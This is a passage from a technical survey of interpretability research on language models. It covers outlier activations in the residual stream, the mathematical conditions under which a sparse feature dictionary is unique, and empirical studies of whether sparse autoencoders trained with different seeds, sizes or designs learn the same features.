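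We know more about how Adam sustains the large coordinates than about how they begin. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a large weight persists only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) measured this push in Pythia, a family of open language models. For the weights that write to the largest coordinates, the raw push was about a hundredth of what was needed to offset the decay. But Adam divides each gradient by the root of a running average of its squares, which amplifies a gradient that is small but persistent. After this division, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates as a group and stayed close to zero for random coordinates. It was no greater for the coordinates that stayed large than for those that later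 collapsed, so the measurement doesn't explain which ones survive.

### Do the outliers do anything?

A coordinate that is large because of the optimiser might still matter to the trained model. The most extreme values, called massive activations, occur mainly at the first token and at delimiters such as punctuation. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) recounts earlier work in which setting even the largest few to zero made a model collapse. They seem to act as constants added to the model's calculation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation turns a token with a massive activation into a nearly constant vector, which attention heads can use as a default target. According to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), other researchers found that outliers in the last layer give a constant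 boost to frequent tokens.

Whether a language model needs outliers is in dispute. *S2D* (2026) calls their extreme size a preventable artefact of training with Adam, which privileges a basis. Vemula tested another artefact theory, that outliers arise because a single residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. The test split the stream into two parts. Layers could write to and erase from the first part but could only add to the second, which the model used to make its predictions.

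In models of 290 million parameters, an outlier still appeared in the protected part. The largest dimension there had an average size 7 times that of the median dimension, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model, but it was more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. However, a control model in the same experiment is evidence that models don't strictly need it. That model normalised the vectors that attention heads compare, which cut the ratio to about 7 and removed the concentration on the first token. Its predictions were about as good as those of the other models.

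The two camps are partly answering different questions. A trained model can depend on its outliers even though another model can learn to predict text equally well without developing any. Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Before any reduction in numerical precision, their outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, and the one trained with Adam averaged 41.5.

Even where an outlier has a function, it doesn't need to lie on an axis. If we rotate the whole trained model, as Elhage and colleagues did, the outlier spreads over all the coordinates and the outputs stay the same. The optimiser and the per-coordinate gains help to explain why the outlier's direction lies so close to an axis in the original model.

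An outlier is also a poor example of a feature, if a feature is a property of the input. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates at the token that attracts the most attention were the same for ten unrelated passages. A coordinate that is always large gives later layers little information about a passage's content. Which coordinates become outliers depends largely on chance. Three versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, had none of their three largest coordinates in common.

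### Meaningful directions without special axes

Language models represent some properties along their own directions in the residual stream. A well-known example is whether a factual statement is true, as Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 (cited by De Varda and colleagues). Researchers can read such a property with a dot product. They can also change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to the stream, which is called steering.

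Neither operation requires special axes, because both work equally well if we rotate the direction along with the stream and the weights. Even if the direction for truth lay along a single coordinate in one version of the model, it would spread over many coordinates in another version that computes the same function.

The models that Elhage and colleagues trained with built-in rotations predicted text as well as the ordinary model, even though their residual streams showed no sign of special axes on the kurtosis test. They could therefore learn to represent what they needed in the stream without favouring its coordinates.

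In ordinary models, a residual coordinate can still be a somewhat better guide to a feature than a random direction, even though the architecture gives no reason to expect it. Averaged across 12 language models, the advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for a model's own axes over rotated ones held for all five groups of linguistic properties they tested. These ranged from word formation to people's ratings of words' emotional qualities. Caples and Neuhaus also mention early evidence, without giving figures, that features learned by sparse autoencoders line up with outlier dimensions.

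Some researchers have begun to use "privileged" for directions defined by what a model does. Guda (2026), for example, uses it for an ordering of directions relative to the direction associated with the model's predicted token.

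## When is a feature dictionary mathematically unique?

An architecture can single out a layer's neurons as axes, but a dictionary usually has more atoms than the layer has neurons. Only the activation vectors, together with a rule for preferring one description of them to another, could therefore make a dictionary unique. Uniqueness can fail because one dictionary allows several equally good codes for the same vector, or because several dictionaries fit the vectors equally well.

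### One dictionary, several codes

Take three atoms in the plane, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) is not a multiple of any one atom, so its code needs at least two, and any pair will do:

$$(2,1) \;=\; 2a_1 + a_2 \;=\; a_1 + \sqrt{2}\,a_3 \;=\; 2\sqrt{2}\,a_3 - a_2$$

All three codes have the same number of non-zero weights. Most SAEs don't allow negative weights, which rules out the last code. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the weights, which is 3 for the first code and about 2.41 for the one with a₁ and a₃, so the code with a₁ and a₃ is best under this penalty. Whether a point has a single best code can therefore depend on the rule used to compare codes.

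The point (3, 3) is easier. It equals 3√2 times a₃, and no other atom can produce it alone.

The general condition depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, gives the zero vector. Any two of our atoms are independent because they point in different directions. The three together are dependent, since a₁ + a₂ − √2 a₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

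A code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero weights is the unique sparsest code for its vector. To see why, suppose another code with no more non-zero weights gave the same vector. The difference between the two codes would then give zero while using fewer atoms than the spark, which is impossible unless the codes are identical. In the example, spark/2 is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one-atom codes such as the one for (3, 3), but not the two-atom codes for (2, 1).

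In n dimensions, any n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Randomly chosen directions reach this maximum with probability one. For 768-dimensional activation vectors, a spark of 769 would guarantee unique codes with up to 384 active atoms, far more than SAEs normally use.

But the spark doesn't measure how close atoms are to being linearly dependent. Two atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, yet replacing one with the other changes the vector by less than 2%. If the reconstruction error is larger than that, it gives us little reason to prefer either atom.

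### Coherence and the restricted isometry property

Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute dot product between any two different unit-length atoms, so it measures how close two atoms come to pointing along the same line. It is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and about 0.71 for the three atoms above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that if coherence is low, no small group of wrong atoms can closely approximate a right one.

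We can make this precise. Any s atoms are independent if (s − 1)μ is less than 1, because their overlaps are then too small to cancel them out. Two codes with k non-zero weights each involve at most 2k atoms, so such codes are unique if

$$(2k-1)\,\mu < 1$$

This test is pessimistic because it assumes every overlap is as large as the largest one. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies a coherence of at least 0.033, however the atoms are arranged. The test can then guarantee unique codes for at most 15 active atoms, but an SAE of this size might use 40.

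The restricted isometry property looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary D has this property at level δ, a number between 0 and 1, if every code z with at most k non-zero weights satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert D z\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

In other words, the vector is about as long as its code, as it would be if the active atoms were perpendicular. Suppose the property holds for codes with up to 2k non-zero weights. If two codes with k non-zero weights give the same vector, their difference gives a vector of length zero, so by the left-hand inequality the difference is zero. The same inequality limits the effect of errors, since two such codes whose vectors are a distance e apart differ by at most e/√(1 − δ). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* requires its dictionaries to satisfy only the left-hand inequality, because that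 is enough for uniqueness.

Checking the property directly is hopeless for a large dictionary. There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096.

### When the data determine the dictionary

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. When we have to learn it, the order and scale of its atoms are always arbitrary. Zhao points out a more serious ambiguity, which is that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

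Sparsity can remove much of this freedom. For example, if a dictionary has three atoms in three-dimensional space and every input uses exactly two of them, in varying proportions, the activation vectors lie in three planes, one for each pair of atoms. Any other dictionary of three atoms that uses two at a time must produce the same three planes. Each pair of planes meets in a line along one of the atoms, so the planes determine the atoms' directions. If every input used all three atoms instead, the vectors would fill the space, and any three independent directions would describe them equally well.

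*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) gives general conditions for unique recovery, including a spark condition on the dictionary. Its motivating example is patches of photographs compressed to fewer numbers. Given enough patches, a successful fit to the compressed data should find the same codes as a fit to the full patches, apart from trivial symmetries. The atoms learned from the compressed patches look uninformative, but cross-correlation recovers the atoms of the original photographs.

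Earlier uniqueness results fixed both the number of atoms and the number active at once, but *A Testable Theory* lets both vary. Suppose a dictionary of M atoms describes every activation vector exactly, using at most K atoms at a time, and suppose the inputs are "rich", meaning that every combination of K atoms occurs in sufficiently varied proportions. The paper proves that every exact dictionary, whatever its size, needs at least K active atoms for some input, and that one with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K. Any exact dictionary with the same M and K has the same atoms, up to order.

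The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more atoms at a time. Its assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Some features exclude each other, so not every combination can occur, and trained SAEs never reconstruct activation vectors exactly.

### Two runs of a sparse autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for reconstruction errors. They imagine training two SAEs separately on unlimited data from the same source. Call the encoders f and f′ and the dictionaries D and D′. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if some reordering of the latents, with sign flips where necessary, brings both the codes and the atoms into agreement. With Π for the matrix that reorders and flips, the conditions are

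$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \lVert D - D'\,\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

Almost any two SAEs meet this definition if the tolerances are large enough, so the important question is how small they can be.

The definition lists codes and atoms separately because agreement on atoms doesn't guarantee agreement on codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary. In a version where each code uses two active atoms, the dictionary's four atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (4, 5) is 4 times the first atom plus 5 times the second, but it is also (2, 1) + 2·(1, 2), which uses only the last two atoms. Every point in the plane has a code on each of these pairs, so one encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. They would produce identical reconstructions and never activate the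 same atom.

This dictionary is contrived. In the general proof, all the atoms lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active atoms, so a basis could replace the overcomplete dictionary. The theorem shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries of trained SAEs have this defect.

To get a positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. They draw two inputs at random and require the inequality to hold only for the group of atoms active on at least one of them. Groups of atoms that never appear in the data don't have to satisfy it, but any guarantee applies only to data from the same source.

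This condition is easier to check, but they measure it with an average. For each group, they compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between atoms, which all equal 1 if the atoms are perpendicular, and average the squared deviations from 1. An eigenvalue of zero means the atoms are linearly dependent, so codes that use them are not unique. In a group of 80 atoms, a single zero eigenvalue raises the average by only about 0.0125, so a low average is encouraging but doesn't prove the condition holds.

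They also need two assumptions about variety in the data:

- For every atom, some pair of inputs has that atom and no other in common. For every two atoms, some pair of inputs has one atom each and no active atoms in common. No two atoms can then always occur together.
- Whenever a given set of k atoms is active, their weights vary in all k dimensions. If two atoms were always active in the ratio 2 to 1, for example, a single combined atom could replace them.

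Under these conditions, two SAEs with small enough errors must nearly agree on both atoms and codes. The proof extends the argument about planes. Each set of active atoms spans a flat patch of the activation space. The isometry condition keeps different patches apart, and the variety of weights ensures that each patch in one SAE nearly coincides with a patch in the other. Two patches that share exactly one atom meet in a line, and the matching patches in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line. This pairs up the atoms one by one. If ε is the largest reconstruction error, the distance between paired atoms, after any sign flip, is at most

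$$\frac{4\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

where ζ measures how varied the weights are. The bound shrinks to zero with the error, and so does a similar bound for the codes.

How small must the error be? The proof requires

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}$$

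If activation vectors have length one and the active atoms are exactly perpendicular, δ is 0, α is 1 and ζ is at most about 1. With 40 active atoms, the error must then be below 0.7% of the vector's length on almost every input. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M had typical errors of about 40%. The theorem shows what makes a dictionary identifiable, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionaries of SAEs like these are identifiable.

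After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original assumption about varied weights was too weak. That assumption required only one varied batch of inputs that share a set of active atoms in the first SAE. The second SAE might divide this batch among several of its own sets of active atoms, leaving too few inputs in each to determine a patch. The revised assumption requires the weights to fill a region with positive volume, so at least one of these sets must still receive a varied batch. They also found that the part of the first assumption about inputs with no active atoms in common is unnecessary.

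Nelson and colleagues name three traits of ordinary SAEs that hinder identifiability. One is the restriction to positive weights, which means an SAE needs two opposite atoms, d and −d, to represent both directions along a line. These atoms sum to zero, so the spark falls to 2 and the classical guarantee no longer covers any non-zero code. This is partly a mismatch with the theory, which doesn't account for the alternative codes that positive weights rule out. They propose keeping the weights with the largest absolute values, regardless of sign.

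The second trait is that nothing in ordinary training keeps the active atoms close to perpendicular, so Nelson and colleagues add a penalty based on their isometry measurement. The third is that the encoder makes a single, nearly linear pass, which may be too simple to find the best code even when the dictionary is good. They replace it with an encoder that refines the code over five steps. Together, the three changes gave almost perfect agreement between runs on one kind of artificial data, but not on real activations.

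### Agreement and truth

Agreement between runs is a weaker goal than finding the true features. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. A method is statistically identifiable if independent runs find the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation they find corresponds to the hidden causes that generated the data.

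Structural identifiability requires statistical identifiability. If two runs give different answers, at most one can be right, so a method that always finds the right answer must give the same answer on every run.

A unique dictionary can still fail to match the causes that generated the data. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and these directions are unique as long as the amounts of variation along them differ. If the data come from two causes that act along (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, principal component analysis can't return both directions because they aren't perpendicular.

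Even when models agree on a set of features, showing that those features match the true causes of the data requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that models that encode and decode their inputs can recover the true causes if reconstruction is perfect and the process that generated the data roughly preserves distances. Researchers can measure whether two SAEs trained on a language model agree, but they can't check in the same way whether both are right, because nobody has an independent list of true causes to compare the features with.

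### Six atoms or nine

Which dictionary is the unique solution can depend on the problem being solved. For example, an SAE can describe the coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues with either six atoms or nine. Suppose the colours and shapes lie along six perpendicular directions, with unit vectors b for blue and s for square, so that a blue square is b + s. The six atoms are the unit vectors along these directions, while the nine include a single atom for blue squares, (b + s)/√2.

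| | Colours and shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Active atoms per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of weights for b + s | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error for b + 1.2s | 0 | 0.02 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct b + s exactly. A sparsity penalty favours the nine-atom dictionary, whether we count the active atoms or add up their weights. Preferring fewer atoms overall favours the six-atom one. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the six-atom dictionary would grow to 40 atoms and the nine-atom dictionary to 400.

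The data can sometimes determine which dictionary is unique. If colour and shape always have equal strength, the activation vectors lie on nine lines, and the nine atoms are the only exact dictionary that uses one atom at a time. The six atoms are also exact in this case, but they are not unique, because adding any vector to all the colour atoms and subtracting it from all the shape atoms leaves every sum unchanged.

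If the two strengths vary independently, the vectors spread over nine planes. The planes for blue squares and blue circles meet along the direction for blue, so we can recover the colours and shapes as in the three-dimensional example. The nine atoms can no longer represent the vectors exactly if only one atom can be active at a time.

A trained SAE, however, can have a sparser code at the expense of some reconstruction error. For b + 1.2s, using the combined atom adds 0.02 to the squared error but reduces the sum of weights by about 0.64, so it gives a lower loss on this input whenever the penalty strength λ is above roughly 0.03. The SAE may then learn the nine atoms even though the data come from the six.

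*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a general account of which dictionaries can minimise the usual loss. As a dictionary gets wider, the best solution divides the data into finer categories. In the limit, every distinct direction in the data gets its own atom, so the dictionary amounts to a list of the activation vectors.

Fixing the number of atoms doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a network represents "dog" along p and "poodle" along a perpendicular direction c, so that a poodle is p + c and any other dog is p. The atoms p and c describe a poodle with weights that add up to 2, while the atoms p and (p + c)/√2 describe it with a single weight of 1.41. Both dictionaries have two atoms and reconstruct every dog exactly, but a penalty on the sum of the weights favours the second, in which the "dog" latent is inactive for poodles. Dorrell proves that in an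 optimal dictionary no latent can be active only when another one is, so the first dictionary, whose "poodle" latent is active only when "dog" is, cannot be optimal.

*A Testable Theory* drops the penalty on the sum of weights. It limits only the number of active atoms and requires the weights to be positive or zero. Under this rule the "dog" latent can stay active for poodles, but the directions are still not unique. If the strengths of "dog" and "poodle" are x and y, then for any number t

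$$x\,p + y\,c \;=\; (x + t\,y)\,p + y\,(c - t\,p)$$

The version in which "dog" becomes inactive has t = −1 and works only if x and y are equal. If "poodle" can be much stronger than "dog", a negative t would give some inputs a negative weight, which breaks the rule. Any positive t still works, and both latents stay active on exactly the same inputs. The data then determine when each feature is active, but not the direction that represents "poodle".

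## Do sparse autoencoders find one dictionary?

A canonical set is unique, complete and atomic. Uniqueness is the easiest of these properties to test, because we can train two SAEs on the same activation vectors and compare their dictionaries. The seed is a number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. If the data determine a single dictionary and training finds it, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents.

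### Two seeds, two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each input. The main pair had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M.

To compare two SAEs, we have to match the latents in one to the latents in the other. Paulo and Belrose measured how alike two latents are by cosine similarity, which is 1 if their directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A in one SAE has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latents C and D in the other, and latent B in the first SAE has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to C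 and D. Pairing A with C, its closest match, leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.6.

They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the latents had a counterpart, compared with only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same fraction, so the strict matching rule had little effect.

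If each run finds a different part of one large dictionary, more runs should find the missing features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

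Some latents without a counterpart have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model was about 87% accurate at identifying which texts activated the latent. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

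Larger dictionaries agreed less, as did SAEs with more active latents per input. Longer training increased agreement. SAEs that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares several SAE designs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. HierarchicalTopK also trains the SAE to reconstruct the vector from fewer active latents. The paper calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do.

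| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

At similar sparsity, the ReLU design is more stable than TopK but reconstructs the vectors less well. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable, so worse reconstruction isn't the whole reason for its stability. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens in the main TopK setting.

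### Do the important latents recur?

Disagreement would matter less if it affected only latents that contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting latents. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones.

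*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. In five models, the 50 latents ranked most important recurred only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 did not recur.

The activation vectors of these five models are stretched along one dominant direction. SAEs with different seeds cover this direction with different sets of partly aligned latents, which rank as important because the direction is so large. The few latents that align closely with it do recur across seeds. The result is therefore about how SAEs divide up one very large direction. It is compatible with the result of Gerasimov and colleagues, who deleted random samples of latents rather than examining only the top 50. With the dominant direction treated separately, other latents ranked as most important, but agreement across the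 whole dictionary was still only 44–68%.

### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about agreement between runs and should make it a standard test of SAEs. Their measure is the average similarity of matched atoms. For two dictionaries of m unit-length atoms,

$$\mathrm{MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\rvert$$

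where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80.

This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, because an average similarity is not a fraction of shared features. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Still, Song and colleagues found more agreement, since about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their SAEs were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different part of the model. They also tried several training settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is what SAEs can reach with careful tuning.

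The two groups disagree about which design is more consistent. In Song and colleagues' experiments, TopK SAEs agreed with one another more than ReLU SAEs did. Rare latents may account for the difference, because many latents in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active, and these lowered the average similarity. Average similarity also rose with how often latents were active in the TopK SAEs, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

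Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate how alike the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

### Attempts to make runs agree

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to increase agreement by tying the atoms to the data. They grouped the activation vectors of an image model into 32,000 clusters and built each atom as a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction:

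$$D = W C + \Lambda$$

Each row of D is an atom, and each row of C is a cluster centre. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to one, and Λ is the correction, whose size has a fixed limit. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for ordinary TopK SAEs, and reconstruction quality was almost the same.

In the published code, however, W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom begins at a cluster centre, and runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) started ordinary TopK SAEs from the cluster centres without constraining them afterwards. Their instability score on DINOv2 was 0.068, compared with 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. The ranking was the same on Pythia-160M. The shared starting point was therefore enough to explain the extra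 stability. The constraint also worsened reconstruction.

If two runs start from the same initialization and reach the same result, we learn little about what other initializations would produce. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about an earlier study that matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Google had trained all of those SAEs with the same seed, which probably contributed to the agreement.

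*Aligned Training* (2026) addresses another possible source of instability, which is that the encoder and decoder can develop independently. It reports better agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues added their three changes to the SAE one at a time: negative weights, then the isometry penalty, then the five-step encoder. Besides comparing atoms, they measured whether two SAEs activate matching latents on the same input. This score is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. For SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, they obtained:

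| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each SAE had 40 active latents per input. An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs had about 23 of these in common, even though their atoms were fairly similar. Allowing negative weights raised this to about 31. The other two changes lowered agreement on Pythia, although the penalty increased the overlap on DINOv2 from 0.524 to 0.585. SAEs trained with the full version reconstructed the vectors best but agreed with each other least. On artificial data with a random dictionary, the same version raised atom similarity from 0.606 to 0.999 and the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that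 training on real activations has trouble reaching the best solution.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, dropped the usual encoder and searched for the best code for each input separately. Across four vision and language settings, this increased the agreement of atoms by 17.6% and of codes by 35.9% relative to the average of six SAE designs. The gains over the best of the six must be smaller.

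Another approach is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After a little further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But this training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

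### What smaller dictionaries miss

A dictionary could be the same on every run and still leave features out. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They also used two from Google's collection for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their method, called stitching, combines latents from two SAEs in one reconstruction. If L is the set of latents taken from the smaller SAE and L′ the set from the larger one, the combined output is

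$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i \in L} z_i\, d_i + \sum_{j \in L'} z'_j\, d'_j$$

where b is a weighted average of the two decoders' constant offsets. Suppose we add one latent from the larger SAE to the whole of the smaller one. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice. For example, if the smaller SAE reconstructs a vector b exactly and we add another latent that also contributes b, the result is 2b. They call a latent of this kind a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of joining them.

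Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent in the larger SAE by its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one. They counted latents below 0.7 as novel for GPT-2 and below 0.4 for Gemma.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768 latents. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The other unmatched latents showed the same pattern on average.

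Leask and colleagues then converted each SAE into the next larger one in two stages. They first added the novel latents one by one, then swapped groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. They repeated this from 768 latents up to 12,288. Both stages reduced the error on average.

The threshold is an imperfect test of whether a latent is new. A latent that combines three perpendicular atoms in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE contained all three. But adding such a latent should increase the error, because it would mostly duplicate information. When Leask and colleagues added latents individually, those below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so most of them probably contained new information.

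The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. It is less clear whether a large enough one would be complete, because the error kept falling as the SAEs grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152, and Leask and colleagues didn't test the very large SAEs that some companies have trained.

### Latents that come apart

A larger dictionary may add missing features, but it often also divides existing ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

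Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. They appeared to be combinations, like a single latent for "blue square" in place of separate ones for colour and shape. Such combinations don't fit a hierarchy in which each broad feature divides into narrower ones, although splitting alone would.

They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first to look for such combinations. The meta-SAE takes each decoder direction as a data point and is trained to reconstruct it from a few more basic directions, called meta-latents. Their meta-SAE for a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 atoms had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four per atom on average.

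The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into those for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

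Many meta-latents also resembled latents in an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. This supports the view that the large SAE's latents combine features that a smaller SAE represents separately.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so nearly half could be specific to individual latents. The direction for Einstein might include a part specific to him, in addition to what he shares with other scientists and famous people. Related features can also have overlapping directions even if the model doesn't build one from the others. And the meta-latents come from another SAE with a limited number of active units, so they may not be atomic themselves.

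### Nested dictionaries

If small dictionaries miss features and large ones split or combine them, one response is to learn several sizes together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. With group sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and ignoring constant offsets, the reconstruction loss is

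$$\sum_j \Big\lVert h - \sum_{i \le m_j} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Nesting is meant to prevent absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one, as "poodle" did for "dog" in the earlier example. Suppose the smallest group contains only the "dog" latent, with direction p, and a poodle is represented as p + c. The group's squared error on a poodle is 2 if the latent is inactive and 1 if it is active with strength 1. The nested loss therefore penalizes leaving the latent inactive for poodles.

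Nesting can make a dictionary less prone to absorption, but the dictionary still depends on group sizes that the designer chooses and the data don't determine. Nesting also doesn't guarantee agreement between runs. Song and colleagues compared seven designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, and found the most agreement between runs in TopK and BatchTopK, which don't use nesting.

### Can benchmarks pick the better dictionary?

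If SAEs disagree, we might hope to test them and keep the best. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the standard set of tests, SAEBench, measures things that a good dictionary should make possible. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of these tests.

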